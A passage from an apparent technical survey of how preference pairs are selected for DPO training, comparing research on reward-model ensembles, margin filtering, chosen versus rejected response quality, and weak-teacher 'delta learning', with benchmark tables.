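DCRM doesn't reduce random error in the scores, and the smaller gaps should let in slightly more label errors. It can weaken length bias, because a long and a short answer are many edits apart, so a pair whose reward gap comes from length gets a low value. The formula also depends on the scorer's scale. At gaps of a few hundredths, the numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the gap. With a reward model whose gaps run to 5 or 10 points, the numerator would be close to 0.5 for every pair, and the method would mostly pick the two most similar texts.

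### Using more than one scorer

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared biases. Taking the lowest score also guards against a bias that only some models have, because a response must score well with all of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of scoring errors, both in selection at run time and in policies trained by reinforcement learning.

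Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, apply a similar idea to DPO data. They take finished preference pairs and use two kinds of scorer to decide which to keep:

1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 pairs drawn at random from the dataset.
2. Calculate two margins for every pair. The external margin is the difference in score from a reward model. The implicit margin is how much more the small model's training raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one.
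3. Convert each margin to a probability that the label is right, by cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and keep the pairs with the highest result:

$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.3 combine to only 0.79. A pair therefore needs support from both scorers to rank near the top.

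The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each selected subset contains 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the data. The first two columns use UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from many models. The last two use the best and worst of five responses from the instruct model.

| Training pairs | Original, base | Original, instruct | Best and worst of five, base | Best and worst of five, instruct |
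|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Largest external margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| Largest combined value | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

The combined value beat the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, but with it the developer doesn't have to know in advance which margin to trust. That mattered in a test on summaries of Reddit posts, where a 3-billion-parameter model won 66.3% of comparisons after training on the pairs with the largest external margins, 30.8% with the largest implicit margins, and 83.3% with the combined value. On a dialogue dataset, the external margin did slightly worse than random selection, while the implicit margin did very well.

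Selection also helped over three rounds of sampling and training. Keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round raised the instruct model's length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%, according to the results table (the paper's introduction swaps this figure with the raw win rate).

All these results come from trained policies. The method removes many pairs with random label errors but is weaker against bias. The small model learns from the dataset's labels, so if the original scorer gave long answers higher scores, the implicit margin will tend to be higher for them too. Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models agreed closely with each other but only weakly with the external margins. A second scorer therefore adds more information if it is of a different kind from the first.

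The comparison with the full dataset also depends on $\beta$. The results in the table use $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the instruct model did about as well when trained on 3,000 selected pairs as on the full dataset. Selection still reduces training a lot in that case, but it doesn't reduce sampling. A developer who draws five responses per prompt and keeps a tenth of the pairs generates 50 responses for each pair kept.

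### Large margins or small ones

Filtering on the score difference alone takes the least compute, and both LLM-jp-4 and CantoneseLLM v2 do it. In the table above, training on the pairs with the largest external margins always beat training on a random tenth of the pairs, but it beat training on the full dataset only when the responses were the best and worst of five. The filter reduces label errors caused by random noise, but it can concentrate a bias in the pairs it keeps. For example, a pair whose score gap is partly due to length is more likely to pass than an equally good pair of equal length.

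Deng and colleagues favor pairs with large implicit margins, but *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest, arguing that DPO makes larger updates on pairs that the model does not yet separate. Training on a tenth of the data, selected this way, matched training on the full dataset. In Deng and colleagues' own experiments, pairs with implicit margins near zero did worse than those with the largest margins on two datasets, but better on the Reddit summaries (43.0% against 30.8%).

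*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests scoring each pair by the size of its external margin minus the size of its implicit margin. The best pairs are then those with a large difference in the reward model's scores but a policy margin that is still small. DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair before training, because the policy and the reference model are identical, so the paper instead computes the implicit margin from the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant.

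In one of their examples, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5. A measure of how far the policy is from the label would add the two margins and rate the pair at 11.7, nearly seven times the average. Subtracting the size of the policy's margin from the size of the reward model's gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the pair ranks lower. GPT-4 agreed more often with the labels of pairs selected by subtraction.

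Huang and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on the top 40% of pairs by this measure, mostly with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Length-controlled win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%. A smaller set of DPO experiments also favoured the measure. It reduces the effect of reward-model errors, random or systematic, that the policy does not share. It offers less protection when both models have the same bias, such as favouring long answers.

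The two uses of the implicit margin conflict less than they seem to, because the margins come from different models. Deng and colleagues measure the margin in a small model already trained on similar labels, so a large positive value suggests that the label fits a pattern in the data. Huang and colleagues measure it in the untrained policy, where a large value means there is little left to learn or the label is wrong.

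### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues identify atypical responses by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar text, so its squared error measures how unusual a response is. When selecting a response, they put scores and errors on a common scale and subtract the weighted error from each score. Unlike MBR-BoN, this method doesn't require comparing candidates with each other.

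Larger networks roughly halved the prediction error but made worse detectors, giving lower accuracy on school mathematics, because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar text. The choice of features mattered more than network size. At n = 512, predicting the features of a random network gave at most 74.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features.

On harder problems, the reward model contributed nothing useful. On the reasoning tasks where selection by score alone had ended at 1.7% accuracy, combining the score with the penalty reached 11.0% at n = 512, while using the penalty alone, which selects the most ordinary response, reached 22.1%. The penalty may be detecting formatting errors rather than scoring errors. In one example, it moved a wrong answer from first place among 1,000 candidates to 996th, but that answer had also ignored the required format.

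The penalty targets biases that appear on unusual text and does not reduce random error or biases on ordinary text. Yu and colleagues tested it only for selecting answers at run time, so its effect on a DPO-trained policy is unknown.

Using the penalty for preference pairs would also require a change. Subtracting it makes an unusual response less likely to score highest but more likely to score lowest. The max-min rule would therefore reject even more unusual responses, and the experiments with 200 and 400 samples suggest that rejecting extreme responses already does harm. A developer could apply the penalty only when selecting the chosen response, as Jinnai and colleagues did with their similarity term, or exclude unusual responses from both sides of the pair.

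## Changing the chosen and the rejected response separately

Drawing more samples under the max-min rule makes the chosen response better and the rejected response worse. Pan and colleagues changed one at a time. They concluded that the chosen response largely determines how well DPO works, and that a larger n helps mainly by finding a better chosen response. They support this with a formula for the policy that DPO aims at and with controlled experiments.

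### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

For a given prompt, let $P_w(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ appears as the chosen response, and $P_l(y)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. Pan and colleagues assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. As with the reward model trained on best-of-n pairs, these probabilities determine the odds that $y$ is the chosen one when it meets $y'$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's predicted odds match them for every two responses:

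$$\beta\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y')}{q(y')} = \log\frac{P_w(y)}{P_l(y)} - \log\frac{P_w(y')}{P_l(y')}$$

As before, $p$ is the policy in training and $q$ is the reference policy. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p(y) \propto q(y)\left(\frac{P_w(y)}{P_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, $P_l$ equals $q$ and the formula reduces to $p = P_w$. The trained model then has the same distribution as the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that we should not expect DPO to produce a model much better than its chosen data.

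They also use the formula to argue that the rejected responses often matter less. Suppose two datasets have the same chosen responses, but one has twice as many rejected responses in the wrong language. If the chosen responses are never in the wrong language, both optimal policies give such text zero probability, so the extra rejected responses make no difference.

The case of $\beta = 1$ is far from practice, though, since Pan and colleagues themselves trained with $\beta = 0.1$. With best-of-n selection, $P_w$ is $nF^{n-1}$ times $q$, so the optimal policy is proportional to $q\,F^{(n-1)/\beta}$. This is the best-of-$N$ distribution with

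$$N = 1 + \frac{n-1}{\beta}$$

For n = 5, $N$ is 41 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 401 at $\beta = 0.01$. In principle, the optimum therefore goes well beyond the chosen responses, and lowering $\beta$ has the same effect as raising n. The optimum also follows the scorer's ranking fully, including its mistakes. Real training runs stop after one or two passes over the data and probably fall well short of this optimum.

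The formula doesn't cover the max-min rule, because both responses come from the same pool and are not independent. Under this rule, a perfectly flexible policy would have no optimum, as with reward models trained on such pairs.

### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They combined the existing responses to each prompt with new ones from Mistral models and scored them all with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. From these they chose five responses per prompt as the best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. They averaged every result over three training runs with different random seeds, which makes it more reliable than most single-run results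 in this field.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The model started at 12.7%.

| Chosen tier (average score) | Rejected tier (average score) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low (−4.90) | Worst (−8.54) | 25.8% |
| Medium (−4.18) | Worst (−8.54) | 26.7% |
| High (−3.22) | Worst (−8.54) | 30.9% |
| Best (−0.93) | Worst (−8.54) | 36.5% |
| Best (−0.93) | Low (−4.90) | 34.5% |
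| Best (−0.93) | Medium (−4.18) | 34.2% |
| Best (−0.93) | High (−3.22) | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response added 10.7 points to the win rate, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9, even though the rejected responses' reward scores covered a wider range. Per point of reward score, the win rate rose by 2.7 points for the chosen response and by 0.5 for the rejected one. The pattern on Open Assistant 2 was similar but weaker. Win rates there ranged from 15.2% to 20.9% when the chosen response was varied and from 19.2% to 20.9% when the rejected one was.

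Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend as the quality of the rejected response changes, although on UltraFeedback each worse tier gave a slightly higher win rate. Xiao and colleagues found that rejecting the lowest-scoring of several hundred samples was harmful. These results don't conflict, because the worst of a handful of responses is much less extreme than the worst of several hundred.

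The other benchmarks support the claim less well. The next table compares the full change in each direction on UltraFeedback, in percentage points. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Chosen raised from low to best | Rejected lowered from high to worst |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +10.7 | +2.9 |
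| TruthfulQA | +6.1 | +3.5 |
| MMLU | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| GSM8K | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| IFEval | +0.9 | +1.4 |

On school mathematics and instruction-following, changing the rejected response had at least as much effect as changing the chosen one, although all four score changes are small enough to be mostly noise. The large asymmetry appears only on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares whole answers.

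### Quality or gap

Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between the two. To separate the effect of a better chosen response from that of a wider gap, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback's original responses.

| Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
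| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Win rates follow the scores of the chosen responses more closely than the gap between chosen and rejected scores. Better chosen responses added 8.7 points at a gap of about 3.5 and 7.1 points at a gap of about 1.4. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Keeping the gap constant meant improving the rejected responses as well, so the larger gains came from improving both responses, not the chosen ones alone.

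In a cleaner comparison from the same table, the datasets with win rates of 31.6% and 28.4% have the same rejected responses and differ only in the chosen ones. Their average chosen scores differ by just 0.58, but their win rates differ by 3.2 points, twice as much per point of score as in the tier experiment. The chosen responses may therefore differ in some way that the reward model's scores don't fully capture, such as which models wrote them.

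Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concluded instead, in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, that absolute quality matters much less than the difference between the responses. They selected 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same high rating and 2,000 in which both had the same low rating. After DPO, a Llama model had a win rate of 2.68% with the high-rated pairs and 2.88% with the low-rated pairs, and a Mistral model had 4.20% and 3.27%. But when the ratings are equal, the choice of winner is close to arbitrary, so $P_w$ and $P_l$ are nearly the same. The formula then predicts that DPO will leave the model roughly where it started, however good the responses are. The result shows that DPO needs some gap, which Pan and colleagues accept.

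Pang and colleagues also trained on 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of rating gap and got the best results from the pairs with the widest gaps. This is weaker evidence than the results from the matched datasets, because a pair with a wide gap usually has a better chosen response too.

### Is fine-tuning on the chosen response enough?

If the chosen response accounts for most of the benefit of preference training, a developer might leave out the rejected one and use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy throughout training. Early in training, every pair has a weight of about one half. The pushes away from the policy's own samples then average out to zero, because the probabilities must sum to one. This leaves the push towards the chosen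 responses and a weak penalty on drift from the reference policy.

Their proof is an approximation for small log-ratios, but the formula for the optimum leads to a similar conclusion. Setting $P_l = p$ and solving for $p$ gives

$$p(y) \propto P_w(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}\; q(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponents are 0.91 and 0.09, so the policy ends up close to the distribution of chosen responses, which is also the target of supervised fine-tuning. In theory, the source of the rejected responses can make a large difference. With best-of-5 data, this policy is equivalent to about best-of-4.6, compared with best-of-41 when the rejected responses come from the frozen reference policy.

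Fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best tier gave a win rate of 35.8%. DPO with rejected responses from the current policy reached 37.6%, and ordinary DPO, with rejected responses from the worst tier, reached 36.5%. Fine-tuning, which uses no rejected responses, therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement over 12.7%. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 18.7% for fine-tuning, 19.0% for DPO with rejected responses from the current policy and 20.9% for ordinary DPO.

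Other experiments don't show this near-match. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, its win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%, while DPO on the same dataset raised it to 9.37%. They suggest that the chosen responses, though better than the rejected ones, were not good enough to imitate. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, had added newer responses and kept the best. Gui and colleagues found only marginal gains from fine-tuning on the best of a model's own samples.

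The two targets explain much of this. Supervised fine-tuning aims to reproduce the chosen responses, which are much better than the student's own if a much stronger model wrote them. If the student wrote them, fine-tuning can raise it only to the level of its own best-of-n, whereas DPO with a small $\beta$ can go further in the same direction. The rejected response therefore matters more when the student generates its own training data, as in most best-of-n recipes.

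### RS-DPO: the worst response or a random one

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this case directly in *RS-DPO*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Open Assistant conversations, drew 16 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, and scored them with 6.9-billion-parameter reward models. Two of their pairing methods used the top-scoring response as the chosen one. One method used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, and the other used a random response from the remaining 15. The table gives results for two sets of prompts, from Anthropic's helpfulness data and from WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval here is the original version, with 300 questions and no length control.

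| Training data | Helpfulness: MT-Bench | Helpfulness: AlpacaEval | WebGPT: MT-Bench | WebGPT: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best response only, fine-tuning | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| Best against random, DPO | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| Best against worst, DPO | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |
| All pairs with a large enough gap, DPO | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.24 | 72.3% |

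Pan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the choice of rejected response makes little difference. Khaki and colleagues themselves say that random rejects make training noisy, because a random draw is sometimes a good response. The table has evidence for both readings. On AlpacaEval, where the standard error is about 2.6 points, the two rules are indistinguishable. On MT-Bench, best-against-worst is ahead on both sets of prompts, and best-against-random is slightly below the starting model. The normal model with equal variances supports the noise explanation, since at n = 16 it puts about 14% of best-against-random pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% of best-against-worst pairs.

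RS-DPO, the method in the last row, was proposed by Khaki and colleagues. It compares all 16 responses with each other and keeps every pair whose gap exceeds a threshold. Many of its chosen responses are therefore not the best of 16, so their average quality is lower than under the other two rules. RS-DPO still did at least as well as best-against-worst, and Khaki and colleagues report that it stayed ahead on MT-Bench after they cut the number of pairs to match. If only the quality of the chosen responses mattered, it should have done worse. The wider range of comparisons may have made up for the lower quality, as the work on connectivity would suggest.

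### How sampling shapes the optimum and the path to it

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that whether better candidates lead to a better policy depends on where the labels come from, although the formula for the DPO optimum seems to imply that they always do. Suppose a developer draws both responses from one distribution, and a labeller prefers one of them with a fixed probability. How often the pair is sampled doesn't affect how often each response is preferred within it, so the sampling distribution cancels out of the odds. If the labeller's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, every sampling distribution that covers all responses gives the same optimum.

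Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only such case. If no single reward per response can account for all the preferences, the policy has to compromise and fits the most frequent comparisons best. More data doesn't remove this dependence on sampling. Best-of-n selection adds another dependence because it also creates the labels, so raising n increases the margins in the reward that the pairs imply.

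They also find that sampling more often from the top of the ranking tends to concentrate the policy on a few responses, and that this effect can build up over repeated rounds of sampling and training. For IPO, a relative of DPO that is easier to analyse, they prove that the policy ends up with a single response per prompt if each round uses the previous policy as its reference and preferences follow a consistent ranking. Mixing in outside responses doesn't prevent this, but keeping a fixed reference policy does. Their experiments simulate choices among four responses and do not train a language model.

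The rejected response can also affect how training approaches its optimum. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that a gradient step raises a response's probability if it wins more often in the data than the policy predicts. The step is larger for responses that appear more often, so including good responses more often strengthens the signal. Responses that never appear get no update, a result Pan and colleagues also use.

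That last result assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a language model. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they trained on a large batch, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to such links between responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives another reason. A log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so lowering the rejected response's probability can dominate training. If both responses become less likely, the lost probability moves to text outside the dataset, which nobody has scored.

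*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) shows that the choice of training pairs affects how fast the policy learns. If the pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the error in the policy's implied rewards shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. If the developer combines uniform pairs with pairs of one probably good and one probably bad response, the error shrinks much faster, and the number of correct digits about doubles with each step. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. The result is still relevant to best-of-n data because the max-min rule supplies only the contrasting pairs.

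### Better selection or better writers

The responses in Pan and colleagues' tiers came from different models. A stronger model's answer is more likely to be in the best tier, so moving from the low tier to the best tier changes both how strictly the developer selects and which models the responses come from. The 10.7-point gain could come largely from using stronger models, and sampling more from a single model would not reproduce that part of the gain. When Xiao and colleagues drew all 400 responses from the student, replacing the rejected response changed the win rate far more than switching between the two best chosen responses.

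Another experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that it also matters which model writes the rejected response. For 10% of the prompts, they drew eight responses from the student and put the highest-scoring one into the pair. It replaced the rejected response unless it scored higher than the existing chosen one, in which case it became the chosen response. The average chosen score didn't change, but the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, the highest in the paper and a larger effect than any change of rejected tier. With 20% of the prompts, the win rate was 39.2%. When the chosen responses were poor, the gain was at most 2 points, so a large gain still seems to require good chosen responses.

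Relying on one reward model is a smaller concern. Every experiment uses Skywork's scores to define quality, so the best tier will contain some responses that Skywork overrates. Pan and colleagues compared Skywork with a judge model on 10,000 prompts where the two disagreed, and training on Skywork's selections worked better. An earlier study by He and colleagues found the opposite with a different reward model and judge, so the result may not hold for other scorers.

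A developer can also get better chosen responses by improving the prompts. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026), Llama-3-8B answered 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts several times each. Its best and worst responses were both better when the prompts were clear and complete than when they were vague. GPT-4o then revised any prompt for which the worse of two sampled responses scored below a threshold. DPO on the revised data raised the win rate from 11.9% to 18.8% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.6% for Mistral, with only two samples per prompt. Paraphrasing the prompts instead lowered Llama's win rate to 9.8%. Revision improves both responses in a pair, so these gains fit the finding that better pairs help even when the quality gap between the two responses stays the same, though the models also trained on different prompts.

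Pan and colleagues always drew eight responses when they selected the best of several from the student, and they argue for larger n by extrapolating from the differences between tiers. For a single model with normally distributed scores, going from 8 samples to 16 raises the expected best score by only about a third of a standard deviation. Testing whether that is enough to matter would require repeating the tier experiment with responses from one model, holding the rejected response fixed and selecting the chosen one from larger and larger pools.

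## Weak teachers that match strong ones

A developer can also build preference pairs without a large sample or a scorer. Two small models each answer every prompt once, and the answer from the larger of the two becomes the chosen response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on such pairs. The student did as well as one trained on pairs that GPT-4o had picked from the answers of much stronger models.

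### The hypothesis

Let $M$ be the model to improve, and let $u$ be the quality of a response by whatever measure the developer cares about. The delta learning hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with the chosen response better than the rejected one, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what $M$ already writes, so supervised fine-tuning on it makes $M$ worse or at best doesn't help.
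2. Preference training on the pair raises the quality of $M$'s responses above that of the chosen response.

This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' inference that DPO should not produce a model much better than its chosen data. But they had assumed that the rejected responses come from the reference policy. Their formula for the optimal policy gives a different result when a weaker model writes them. Suppose responses differ only in quality, which is normally distributed with the same variance for the student, the chosen responses and the rejected ones. If the averages are $\bar u_0$, $\bar u_w$ and $\bar u_l$, the optimal policy has an average quality of

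$$\bar u_0 + \frac{\bar u_w - \bar u_l}{\beta}$$

The student's final quality is its starting quality plus a multiple of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. For a given gap, the absolute quality of the chosen responses doesn't matter. The formula assumes independent draws, which is reasonable when the responses come from two separate models. But real responses also differ in other ways, and the same arithmetic applies to any trait that is more common among the chosen responses.

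### Three bold sections over two

In their first test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count and control. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for them. They had the same model write responses with an exact number of headings, then trained it on 16,384 examples in several ways.

| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
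|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 sections | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning on responses with three sections lowered the number of sections the model wrote, because it already wrote more than three. Training on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised the number almost fourteenfold. Reversing the pairs lowered it, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect, so the difference between the paired responses caused the change.

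In one of the resulting answers, nearly every word was in bold. The pairs trained the model to use more bold text but set no limit, and it used far more than any reader would want. Training could exaggerate length, or any other trait that separates chosen from rejected responses, in the same way.

The effect was much smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. This order matches the hypothesis, but a gain of 0.4 points is close to what a different random seed might produce.

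They also removed every UltraFeedback response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses cut it to 56.1.

### Two small models against a pool of 22

The main comparison uses Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with a fully published training recipe. For its preference data, 22 models, including GPT-4o and others with 70 billion parameters or more, responded to about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o rated the responses, at a cost of about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-rated response became the chosen one and a lower-rated response became the rejected one. This is best-of-n selection across different models instead of repeated samples from one model.

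Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, except for some duplicates, and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they replaced the original responses with one from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct as the chosen response and one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct as the rejected response, without using a judge. Generating the data took about 6% of the original compute. They built two more datasets from other pairs of small models. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks and four of the individual results.

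| Preference pairs | Average | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Tülu 3, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |

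Data from the best pair of small models matched the Tülu 3 data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses at only 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data. The result is best read as a tie, since the small lead over Tülu 3 comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, the models trained on the two datasets both average 66.1. Geng and colleagues also tuned the settings for each dataset and kept the best of five random seeds for their best setup, as the Tülu 3 developers had done with theirs.

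"Weak" describes the teachers' average ability, and a weak teacher can still be strong on a particular benchmark. Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5, about the same as the student, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's 31.2. The student's gain on MATH could therefore come partly from a teacher that is better at math.

School mathematics is a cleaner case. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7% on GSM8K, slightly below the student's 76.0%, yet training the student to prefer its answers to those of the 1-billion-parameter model raised the student's score to 81.5%. The contrast between the two sets of answers helped, although each set did harm by itself. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026, slides) reports that the student's score fell to 70.3% after fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone and to 46.4% after fine-tuning on the smaller model's.

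The student had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on human-written and GPT-4o responses, so the experiment shows only that the preference stage does not need strong teachers.

### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by pairing all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This gave 21 pairings, each with the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between two models' average ratings. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the dataset from each pairing, using the same 100,000 prompts.

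Performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B all lie on the flat part of this curve, which would explain the tie. This may also explain why a larger sample budget eventually stops helping, since widening the gap adds little once it is wide enough.

When the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averages 45.8, or 11.4 points below the student, the pairs helped less than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, better ones made little further difference. DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's responses as chosen gave larger gains than fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses.

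The two findings are hard to separate within one model family. A pairing with a wide gap usually has a poor rejected response as well as a good chosen one, and only seven models generated the responses in all 21 datasets. Pan and colleagues varied the two responses separately and found that the chosen response mattered more, though the effect was large only on AlpacaEval 2.

Training on pairs that preferred a 72B model's response to a 32B or 14B model's response made the student worse than it was before training. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues conjecture that this does the most damage when both responses are much better than the student's own. A 32B model's answer is a good example for an 8B student, so training the student to reject it discourages behaviour the student should learn.

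The conjecture doesn't explain why pairing 32B with 14B, also two strong models, did not push the student below its starting point. Another possibility is that two models of nearly equal quality differ mainly in style, so the student mostly learns style. Label noise alone would be a weaker explanation, since labels unrelated to quality should leave a model roughly where it started, as the pairs with three sections on both sides did. Training a much stronger student on the same 72B-over-32B pairs would test the conjecture directly. If the conjecture is right, the harm should disappear.

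### Labels without a judge

Ranking responses by model size ignores their content, so a pair is mislabeled whenever the smaller model writes the better answer. Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens by having GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. GPT-4o's labels matched the size labels on 80.5% of them.

Replacing the size labels with GPT-4o's changed nearly a fifth of them but did not improve the average score, which was 63.4 with the size labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. All pairs have the same weight at the start of DPO, so a reversed pair cancels out roughly one correct pair. If 19.5% of the labels were wrong at random, 61% of the initial training signal would remain, still in the right direction. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because labels are most likely to be wrong on pairs of nearly equal quality.

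However, both sets of labels in the experiment are imperfect. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time, so some of the disagreements could be GPT-4's mistakes.

GPT-4o's labels gave a higher score than size labels on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but a lower one on AlpacaEval 2 (29.9 against 36.1). The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had favoured long responses, which AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled score does not reward. Size labels can't have this bias, because they are assigned without looking at the responses. In the Qwen pairs, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777).

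Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked size labels against known correct answers, counting only pairs in which one response was right and the other wrong. The larger model was correct in 66.3% to 66.8% of these pairs on school mathematics, and in 84.5% to 89.1% on questions that require searching for information. Although the student, Qwen3-8B, was better than all the models that wrote the responses, the best single pair of models raised its average by 4.7 points on reasoning benchmarks and 3.0 points on search benchmarks. The gain was therefore larger where the labels were noisier.

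In the search experiments, training on one 7B-over-3B pair made the student worse even though more than 80% of the labels were correct, so accurate labels are evidently not enough. Sun and colleagues used ORPO for these tasks, a method that combines preference training with fine-tuning on the chosen response, because DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. Imitating a weaker model may have offset what the student learned from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

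### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

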